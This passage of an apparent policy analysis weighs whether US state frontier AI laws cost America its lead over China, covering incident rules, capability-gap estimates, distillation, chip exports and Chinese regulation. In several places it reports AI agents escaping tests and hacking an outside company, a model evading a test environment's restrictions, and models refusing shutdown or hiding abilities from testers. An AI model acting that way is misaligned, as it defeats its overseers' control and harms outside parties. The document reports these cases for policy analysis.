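SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect a year later, so New York cannot yet have penalized anyone under it, although companies may be preparing for it. Ziosi and co-authors say California is still making its first decisions about how to implement SB 53, such as which companies to cover and how much detail to expect in a framework.

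The public can't yet see how many incidents developers have reported. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first summary until 2027. The attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports is also due in 2027.

In July, in the best-known incident of the year, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is unsurprising given how the law defines a reportable incident. Loss of control of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" counts, but the law reserves that term for risks to more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property. A model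 deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

SB 1047 might have required an incident report within 72 hours. It defined an incident to include a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of technical controls, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. The main complaint about SB 53 in its first year was that it required too little, which is more important for the claim that state law slows developers.

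In August, OpenAI urged California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*; Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It would be unlikely to do this if it found the law a serious handicap. But OpenAI had just been embarrassed by cybersecurity incidents, and a large company can also gain from rules that its smaller competitors find harder to meet, as Sacks says Anthropic does. The request is decent evidence that SB 53 does not hurt OpenAI much, but we can infer little from it about other developers.

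California Attorney General Rob Bonta also opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and then served a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued, alleging that the company's lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). A lawsuit takes up executives' time and could frighten other developers, so it supports the opponents' case. But this one followed an actual intrusion, and a company that hacks another can expect legal trouble whether or not its state has a frontier law.

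Nobody seems to have reported that SB 53 delayed a release. The clearest delay of 2026 came from the federal government, when the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks in June, as Lawfare described in October.

Progress has meanwhile sped up at Anthropic, one of the covered developers. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the increase came from AI helping with the research.

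This finding rules out a delay large enough to cancel the acceleration, but it can't prove that SB 53 is harmless, because nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have moved without it. AI assistance could have sped up the work a lot while the law slowed it slightly. A delay of five or six days a year, as in the example above, would be far too small to show up in such a measurement. Anthropic is also a poor test case, since it endorsed the bill and had already published a safety framework, so the law probably changed its habits less than it would change those of a reluctant company.

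### Frontier models below the threshold

SB 53 may not apply to many of the models it was written for. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is below the law's threshold. He added that outsiders had usually overestimated the computing used for Claude models.

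If Kaplan's count of operations includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as the statute's does, those models are not "frontier models" in California or New York. Anthropic would then have no legal duty to publish a report when it released them, and the law encourages but does not require companies to report incidents involving such models. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained, or started to train, any model above the threshold, and its general framework would still have to cover that model.

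This weakens the case that SB 53 slows developers, because the law can hardly delay models it doesn't cover. It also weakens the case for the law about as much. In the earlier inequality, both *q*, the added chance of losing the lead, and *r*, the share of the danger that the law removes, get smaller. Newsom warned of this problem when he vetoed SB 1047, which set its threshold at the same number of operations.

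By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model. It has to consider whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered, and Kaplan's remark about mistaken estimates suggests that they often can't. A lower threshold would cover more models and perhaps more companies, so the law may cost more in later years than in 2026.

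### The patchwork claim

Opponents also argue that the burden comes from the number of state laws rather than any single one. They often cite 1,000 or 1,200 state AI laws, but those figures appear to come from counts of bills introduced, most of which never pass. In a December 2025 fact sheet, the White House used the lower figure correctly, complaining that states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills. The National Conference of State Legislatures found that 38 states adopted or enacted about 100 measures in 2025.

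Most of these measures have little to do with training frontier models. California's 2026 bills apply to employers, advertisers, online platforms, health care providers and attorneys, among others (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). One of them, the No Robo Bosses Act, would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. Newsom also vetoed some of the year's bills after they passed both chambers. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists the outcomes.

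Far fewer states have a law specifically about frontier developers. John Bailey names three, California, New York and Illinois, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Michigan legislators have also considered a frontier bill. The institute generally favors free markets, but Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

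A company like OpenAI has to follow more than three state laws. Because it sells a chatbot and employs people, it is also subject to state laws on chatbots and on automated decisions at work. Complying with these laws costs money, and they may reduce what customers will pay for AI, which would eventually leave less to spend on training. That effect on the race with China is real but indirect, and opponents who cite the total number of bills have not measured it. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is more convincing from a small business that uses AI in 20 states.

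The differences among the frontier laws themselves are so far manageable. Ziosi and co-authors write that SB 53 inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois. Cooley thinks companies can use a single compliance program for California and New York if they allow for the differences. A developer can meet both states' ordinary incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, and both laws set a 24-hour limit when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Both laws also let the state accept a federal incident report instead of a state one if the federal standard is at least as strict.

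Duplicate rules waste some effort, but conflicting rules would do more damage. If one state required a developer to publish a test result that another required it to keep secret, the developer could not comply with both. The texts of the California and New York laws create no such conflict. One could arise if New York used its power to write further rules, or if a dozen more states passed similar laws with different wording. The patchwork argument is therefore a better reason for Congress to set a common standard soon than a description of what developers face now.

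Some legislators now want to go beyond disclosure. Bonta and a California state senator have proposed a bill to slow AI development with "speed limits", as the headline of CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* calls them. Because such a law is meant to slow developers, opponents would not need to prove that it does, and its sponsors would have to argue that the delay was worthwhile.

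## How large the American lead is and what determines it

The harm from any such delay depends on the size of the lead. In June 2026 David Sacks said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that "every month counts". He was arguing against an agency that would vet AI models as the Food and Drug Administration vets medicines, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. His figure was close to the published estimates of the time. In July some observers concluded from a Chinese model, Kimi K3, that the lead had disappeared.

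### How researchers measure the gap in months

Researchers measure the gap in months by scoring the best Chinese model and finding when an American model first reached that score. The score has to combine many tests, because a model can be excellent at writing code and poor at mathematics.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), adapts a method from school examinations. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

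probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI finds the ability and difficulty values that best fit the results, which puts all the models on one scale.

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and found it about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. The estimates differ because CAISI and DeepSeek used different tests. On one mathematics competition, DeepSeek's model scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5, a leading American model, scored 100. DeepSeek's model was further behind on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, where it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78, and on a set of hacking problems, where it scored 32 percent to GPT-5.5's 71. CAISI is an American agency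 and may prefer to find America ahead, but its estimate is more believable than DeepSeek's because it chose its tests before it saw the results and developers can't easily train for a private test.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines public test results in a similar index. It found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Its list of models for this comparison ends in December 2025.

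Points on the index convert only roughly into months. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of five points is worth

5 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months.

The frontier advances in jumps, so a gap in points doesn't convert to months at a fixed rate. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average eight points and four months behind the best closed ones. At the frontier's average rate of progress, eight points would equal almost seven months.

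Percentages are harder still to interpret, because a 3 percent lead could be a week's progress or a year's, depending on how fast scores rise on a given measure. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of its Chinese rival in March, which Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) described as near parity. Bloomberg Intelligence, using a different measure, put the gap at 15 percent early in the year and 9 percent in May, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

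All these comparisons leave out models that companies keep to themselves. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, also points out that the usual measure looks backward. It gives the time since American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. A government worried about losing the lead would want to know how long China will need to match today's best American model. That figure is a forecast, and it can be much larger.

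### Kimi K3

The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights later that month. It had 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), making it by far the largest open-weight model. The immediate reaction was that China had caught up, as in Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

Kimi K3's results varied greatly from test to test. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported its scores in very hard mathematics and in web-page coding, which people judge by comparing the results and voting. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gave its score on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines nine tests of economically useful work. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, measured its hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment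 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Web-page coding, rating from votes | 1,679 | 1,631 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Artificial Analysis index | 57 | 60 (Claude Fable 5) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, expert mathematics | about 39% | close to 90% |
| Simulated attack on a company network, 32 steps | 17 steps on average | 28.5 steps on average |
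| Full takeover of a target program, 41 attempts | 0 | 20 on average |

Moonshot published its own results on 35 tests. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 observed, 24 of the tests concerned vision or agentic tasks, and none covered hacking, biology or serious mathematics. The results support the claim that Kimi K3 had caught up in coding, which is commercially important, but not that it had caught up in general.

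The model's weakness at hacking is especially relevant to an argument about national security. But it completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the completed attack is weak evidence of what the model could do to a real company.

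Kimi K3 was priced below its American rivals. According to Axios, it ranked above Opus 4.8 in a broad comparison of text answers and cost about 40 percent less. But a lower price per token (the unit of text that customers pay for) saves less if the model uses more tokens. In *On Kimi K3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted that all of the model's published results came from its highest effort setting, which typically used many more tokens than Fable or Sol did in similar tests.

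Estimates of the remaining gap ranged from nothing to six months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, as reported in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. Mowshowitz thought Kimi K3 was at least four months behind and most likely six. scaling01 put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind using the Artificial Analysis index, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind using a preliminary score on Epoch's index. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 percent of its weight to agentic tasks and short coding problems, which were Kimi K3's strengths. Epoch's index covers a wider range of abilities and adjusts for how hard each test is, so the longer estimate is the better guide to general capability.

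scaling01 projected from past trends that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. The projection had a margin of error of several months.

### The gap in late 2026

Later scores barely changed the estimate for Kimi K3. In October, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, gave Epoch's scores as 163 for Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3. At the average rate, that five-point gap equals a little over four months.

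Other Chinese developers also advanced. Bloomberg Intelligence cut its estimate of the gap to about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China was two to three months behind. The newspaper is state-run and has an incentive to print good news, but it also quoted Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, who said Chinese models were weak at demanding reasoning and tool use.

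By the end of November the gap seemed more likely to grow. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Z.AI (Zhipu) had missed its November date for a new flagship model. The sources blamed better American safeguards against distillation, among other causes, and said new limits on computing could push the release into 2027. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's flagship had also stalled. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that the gap could be up to nine months.

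Sacks's estimate of six to nine months was therefore reasonable in June, probably a little high in July, and possibly right again by December. The lead is real and short, but whether it is short enough for premise 3 to hold depends on how long a delay the law in question causes.

### Whether American regulation explains Kimi K3

Sacks treated Kimi K3 as a warning about American regulation. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reported that he objected to bans on new data centers and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. Much of this was still under debate. Anthropic had suggested only five weeks earlier that the government should have power to block unsafe models, so its suggestion can't have slowed models that were already finished.

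Only one of the three state frontier bills, SB 53, was in force. The Commerce Department had let Anthropic restore its two withdrawn models before Kimi K3 appeared. Local votes against data centers could eventually leave American developers with less computing power, but a site that a town rejected in 2025 would probably not have been training models by mid-2026 even if the town had approved it.

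Kimi K3 was also less surprising than the headlines suggested. Mowshowitz noted that its preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. A sudden effect of American regulation would more likely have shown up as a change in the American trend.

The longer record gives Sacks's broader argument some superficial support. In SCSP's reading of Epoch's chart, the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then rose to 9 by that November. President Biden's executive order on AI, which Sacks said hamstrung American companies, was in force from October 2023 to January 2025, nearly the same period in which the gap narrowed.

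But the order's reporting duty for developers applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading American models of those years, took less than a third of that. A better explanation for the narrowing gap is that Chinese developers started far behind and had American successes to imitate. State law didn't cause the narrowing, because the gap was narrowest a year before SB 53 took effect.

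Caution by American companies may make the lead look smaller than it is. scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models because their legal position was uncertain, and guessed that more thorough safety testing could hide another month of American lead. This is the best evidence that actual or expected rules affect comparisons of released models. But the companies' own engineers can still use unreleased models.

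### Chips, money and people

Computing power is the largest American advantage. Epoch AI calculates in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Developers need computing to train large models and serve customers, but they use most of it for experiments, so a company short of chips discovers less.

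American firms supplied 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. The figure is based on who designed the chips, so an Nvidia processor in a Chinese data center counts toward the American share. In a piece published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith wrote that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. The shortage of computing power affects even successful Chinese developers. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers to Kimi because of it, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*.

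Part of the American lead comes from greater spending. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI investors, plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. The largest American technology companies together were spending over $700 billion on data centers in 2025 and 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs figure quoted by the Washington Examiner.

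China is better placed in energy. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, lists energy, talent and data as resources that let Chinese developers rival American ones, and describes their computing deficit as large and growing. American companies can get the chips but have to find sites and electricity for them. Decisions about power lines and building permits are therefore more likely to affect the lead than a duty to publish a safety plan.

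The evidence on talent is mixed. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living, and Epoch notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. But Stanford found that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States had fallen 89 percent since 2017, a decline that began long before any state bill on frontier AI.

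Published research helps both sides. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, which worked through problems at length before answering, several other developers built their own within months. American laboratories are also free to copy a training method published by the Chinese developer Moonshot and used in Kimi K3, which reached the same performance with 20 percent less computing. Chinese developers that publish their models' weights share even more. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) contrasts this open strategy with the American reliance on very large amounts of computing. Epoch concludes that neither original nor copied ideas are likely to make up for a tenfold shortage of computing.

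### What a follower loses when the leader slows

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, helps followers more than leaders, because only a follower has a stronger model to learn from. Epoch thinks distillation can let a developer get several times as much out of its computing power, though it calls the evidence patchy. The gain is larger for narrow skills, such as solving mathematics problems, than for general ability, and it shrinks when the new model is much smaller than the one it copies.

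Chinese companies appear to have distilled American models on a very large scale. Anthropic attributed more than 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to four of them: at least 28.8 million to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Nobody outside Anthropic has verified these numbers, and the company competes with the firms it accuses. More exchanges also didn't always mean a better model, since Moonshot produced the strongest Chinese model of the summer with about an eighth of Alibaba's total. SCSP, which wants tougher action against distillation, accepts that test scores can't distinguish the abilities Chinese companies engineered from those they copied.

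If Chinese progress depends partly on American models, slowing the Americans eventually slows the Chinese too. Let *t* be the time American developers lose and *s* the share of Chinese progress that comes from American models. As a rough approximation,

lead lost = (1 − *s*) × *t*.

If *s* is zero, a 30-day delay shortens the lead by 30 days. If *s* is 0.4, the same delay shortens it by 18 days. The delay would leave the lead unchanged only if *s* were 1, and no serious estimate is that high.

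Nobody knows the value of *s*. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that policymakers should be trying to find out. They separate the capabilities China develops with its own chips, people and data from those it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models in research. For anyone considering a slowdown, they say, the gap that matters is the one that would exist after American companies had slowed, which could be quite different from today's.

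Z.AI's missed deadline is some evidence that *s* is well above zero, at least for that company. Its flagship model fell behind schedule when American developers made their models harder to copy. But this account comes from an anonymous source, and Z.AI still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the same month.

The formula also makes the case for delay look stronger than it is in the short run. Chinese developers can keep learning from models that are already available, so an American slowdown would take time to affect them. Epoch also expects leading companies to use their own models increasingly to speed up research, so losing a week early could put them more than a week behind later.

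These refinements hardly matter for a disclosure law. The previous section's generous estimate was a loss of five or six days a year. Even if *s* were zero, and nothing else changed, such a law would take more than 20 years to use up a four-month lead. Premise 3 fails for SB 53 unless the law turns out to be far more burdensome than anyone has yet shown. Sacks's remark that every month counts is a serious objection to policies that would set American AI development back by months.

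### Selling Nvidia chips to China

Export controls can change the gap by months, and the US has both tightened and loosened them since 2025. In April of that year, the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier controls. It reversed the decision in July, and in December Trump said Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government.

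Beijing then directed customs agents in January 2026 to block H200 imports, and officials told companies to buy the chips only when necessary, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. The permission to sell therefore probably added less to Chinese computing capacity than either side had expected. Each chip that got through would still have been valuable, because the H200 is an improved version of the H100, and Feith wrote that Huawei's newest processor lagged the H100 of 2022.

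Chinese developers have other ways to get American chips. In March 2026 the Justice Department announced a $2.5 billion smuggling case, which the chairman of the House China committee said would be the largest export control violation in American history. Companies can also rent Nvidia chips in data centers outside China, which export controls did not prevent. On November 19, 2026, a Commerce Department rule began requiring licenses for large-scale access of this kind.

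The best available indication of how much American chips help a Chinese developer comes from Moonshot. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Moonshot has a motive to exaggerate the harm, and companies may get around the rule as they did earlier ones. But even a tenth of that delay would exceed the estimated burden of SB 53.

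Some people who warn that regulation will help China also want to sell it chips. Scott Alexander complained about this on Astral Codex Ten, though one reader who shared the worry about regulation replied that he did not support the sales. Warning about regulation and supporting chip sales are compatible if the sales strengthen the American side. Supporters argue that Chinese companies that buy from Nvidia will keep building on its software, while Huawei loses the customers and revenue it needs to improve. Yu lent this some support in China Daily, where he said that Chinese chips often use incompatible software and that developers lose time adapting their models to each one. Beijing's effort to discourage purchases also suggests that it sees dependence on Nvidia as a danger.

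Opponents answer that the sales relieve the chip shortage holding Chinese developers back. Anthropic argues that China has world-class researchers and that limits on computing keep them from catching up. If Beijing is already forcing its companies to switch to Huawei, their dependence on Nvidia gives the United States less influence, and the chips would help them in the meantime. This reply seems stronger while Huawei can't make enough good chips. If it learns to, the controls will matter less and Nvidia will have lost the market anyway.

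Nvidia has made both parts of the claim, the one about "doomers" and the one about state laws. In 2025 it dismissed the Biden administration's planned worldwide limits on chip exports as "doomer" thinking. That November its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the *Financial Times* that China was going to win the AI race. He blamed Western cynicism and the prospect of 50 different sets of state rules, and contrasted them with China's energy subsidies. He soon softened the prediction, saying that China was just behind and that America could win by racing ahead.

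No state frontier AI law was in force when Huang spoke, so his complaint about such laws was a forecast. Repealing them would not remove China's separate advantage of subsidized electricity. Nvidia also earns money from the sales it was defending, and the limits it called "doomer" thinking were partly meant to keep advanced chips from reaching China through other countries. According to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026), Huang and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have disagreed about China and open-source AI all year.

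## What China requires of its own AI developers

The fourth premise of the paired charge is that China will not restrict its own developers as American governments restrict theirs. When Sacks relied on this premise in January 2025, in his complaint about Biden's order, a rule that had been in force for 17 months already required Chinese companies to go through a government check before offering a chatbot to the public at home. But the check mostly concerns what the chatbot writes and barely covers the dangers that SB 53 addresses.

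### The steps before a public launch

China began with narrower rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The algorithm provisions took effect on March 1, 2022, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, and the deepfake rules require providers to verify users' real identities. The main regulation for chatbots is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which seven agencies issued in July and which took effect on August 15. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Companies and laboratories that don't offer their models to that public are exempt, so a developer can train a model of any size and use it internally without filing anything under these measures.

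A company that has built its own model and wants to launch a chatbot in China has to do roughly the following:

1. **Check the training data.** The company samples each source before collecting from it, and rejects the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It then filters everything before training.
2. **Test the answers.** It compiles at least 10,000 keywords and 2,000 test questions. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks.
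3. **Test the refusals.** It needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a model can't pass by avoiding every sensitive subject.
4. **File twice.** The company files its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and files the service itself through the CAC's provincial office, with a safety assessment.
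5. **Label the output.** It marks generated images and video as artificial, and displays the model's name and filing number in the app.

The test figures come from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China that took effect on November 1, 2025. In *Cybersecurity 2026*, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Fangda Partners, describe the "dual filing" in the fourth step. The duty to label predates the more detailed labelling measures that took effect in September 2025. Zhitong Caijing (2025) reports that Beijing's regulators remind companies of these measures when publishing new filings.

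In practice, the work can exceed these minimums. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes a safety assessment of more than 100 pages and, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, a test of 20,000 to 70,000 questions. But the article expresses doubt that this is a major inconvenience for a large company.

Estimates of how long filing takes range from two to six months. Beijing officials announced in February 2026 that they had cut the average to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). They were promoting the city's digital economy at the time, so this may be close to the best case. A guide from the vendor Tech Jacks Solutions estimates three to six months for a company with its own model, which goes through a provincial and then a national review. An app that runs on a model somebody else has already filed needs only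 a local registration, which the guide estimates takes two to three months.

The number of filed services has grown quickly. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) reports 64 by December 2023 and 302 a year later. The total was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By October 31, 2026, it was 1,245, with another 955 apps registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's official notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The CAC accepted 133 new services in September and October. The filing system doesn't appear to keep many products off the market, although the notice doesn't count refusals or companies that gave up.

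Two scholars quoted in ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many firms now need no license and only have to register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment writes that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. They may both be right about different companies or different years. But if officials can delay a launch by not accepting the paperwork, the developer needs their approval, even if the procedure is called registration. The frontier AI laws in California and New York don't give officials that power.

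### Political content and ordinary harm

The Interim Measures require providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and forbid content that incites subversion, encourages separatism or harms the nation's image. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. The national standard lists 31 risks and groups eight of them under socialist values, including terrorism and pornography as well as political offenses. Each of the eight needs at least 200 keywords and 50 test questions. A commercial risk, such as disclosing trade secrets, needs only 20 questions and has no minimum number of keywords.

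These rules visibly affect the models. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) reports that tests of major Chinese models found systematic limits on subjects such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi Jinping. Wang argues that Beijing regards ideological control as a core part of "AI safety". This is easy to miss because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official who promises AI *anquan* may mean preventing loss of control over a model, data leaks or forbidden opinions.

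Other provisions resemble those in American consumer protection law. Providers must get people's consent to train on their personal information, and they must respect intellectual property. Under the national standard, parents must be able to limit a child's use of the service. The standard also requires a convenient way for users to keep their conversations out of training, such as an option no more than four clicks from the main screen.

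China added to these consumer rules in April 2026, when the CAC and four other departments issued measures on chatbots that imitate human personalities, restricting what companies may do with users' conversations (GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026)). The measures took effect in July. That month the CAC announced that a campaign against misuse of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 offending products and removed more than six million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest by the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. These figures cover AI products in general and don't show that regulators examined any frontier model for dangerous abilities.

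### Catastrophic risk

The national standard's list of 31 risks does not mention weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. Instructions for building a weapon might fall under the catch-all for content that other laws prohibit, but a 90 percent pass rate would be far too low for answers that could help somebody kill thousands of people.

The Chinese documents that discuss catastrophe are mostly guidance. In September 2024 a standards committee under the CAC published the first AI Safety Governance Framework. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the framework did not rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The second version, published a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of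 control" a principle of governance.

The third version, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on September 14 and treats some of these dangers as already present. The committee writes that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and asks whether humans will lose control of the speed and direction of its development. It cites reports of models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test and into a real outside system. The last case is presumably the OpenAI agents' hack of Hugging Face in July. Andreessen uses the word "doomer" loosely enough that it would include the committee's members.

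The committee also calls innovation the first priority, and it counts other countries' export controls among the safety risks because they could cut off China's supply of chips. Companies don't have to follow the framework. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), described it as a yardstick that regulators can use when they supervise companies. Companies have some reason to follow it, since the same regulators accept or delay their filings, but this is much weaker than a duty backed by a penalty.

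In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that come closer to an operational requirement. Developers are supposed to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by an agent, and users are supposed to keep the final decision. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the risks. The Straits Times notes that Chinese standards allow but do not require developers to commission outside safety assessments.

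China's nearest equivalent to the British and American government testers is the China AI Safety and Development Association. It launched in February 2025 as a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Xue Lan, one of the guests on Senator Sanders's panel, is among its leading figures. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) concluded that it mainly represented China abroad. It did not test frontier models itself or impose binding requirements on developers. Some of its members do run tests, such as checking whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals, but the quality of that work is sometimes unclear.

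Voluntary company pledges add a little to these requirements. In May 2024 Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, joining Western developers in pledging safeguards for large models (Sheehan 2024, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*). Sheehan also found that Chinese universities were producing much more safety research than the leading Chinese AI companies, in contrast to the United States.

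The gap between the warnings and the binding rules matters in practice. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment, according to The Straits Times. The 31 risks that Chinese developers must test for all concern training data and generated content, so a model could pass every required test and still get around such restrictions.

Chinese interest in catastrophic AI risk seems to be more than a show for foreigners. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) examined 61 Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on superintelligent AI. It found that 85 percent of the articles and posts were neutral in tone, and that two of the essays had probably reached more than a million readers each. Chinese writers often cut the essays' passages about the Chinese Communist Party but kept the warnings about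 AI. In July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

Binding rules could follow. In 2024 the party's leaders called for a system to oversee AI safety, in a passage of their plan on disasters and public health rather than online content. In July 2026 China's main planning agency said it would speed up work on a general AI law, according to Merits & Tree. The authorities were also building a safety benchmark for large models that month, though Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, mentions data leaks and false answers as its concerns. But Sheehan often heard Chinese policy advisers repeat a party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." That is a substantial reason for caution in forecasting a Chinese equivalent of SB 53.

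### Whether China is laxer or stricter than American states

The table compares the Chinese rules for public generative AI services with California's SB 53.

| | China | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Filing required before public launch, and officials can withhold acceptance | None |
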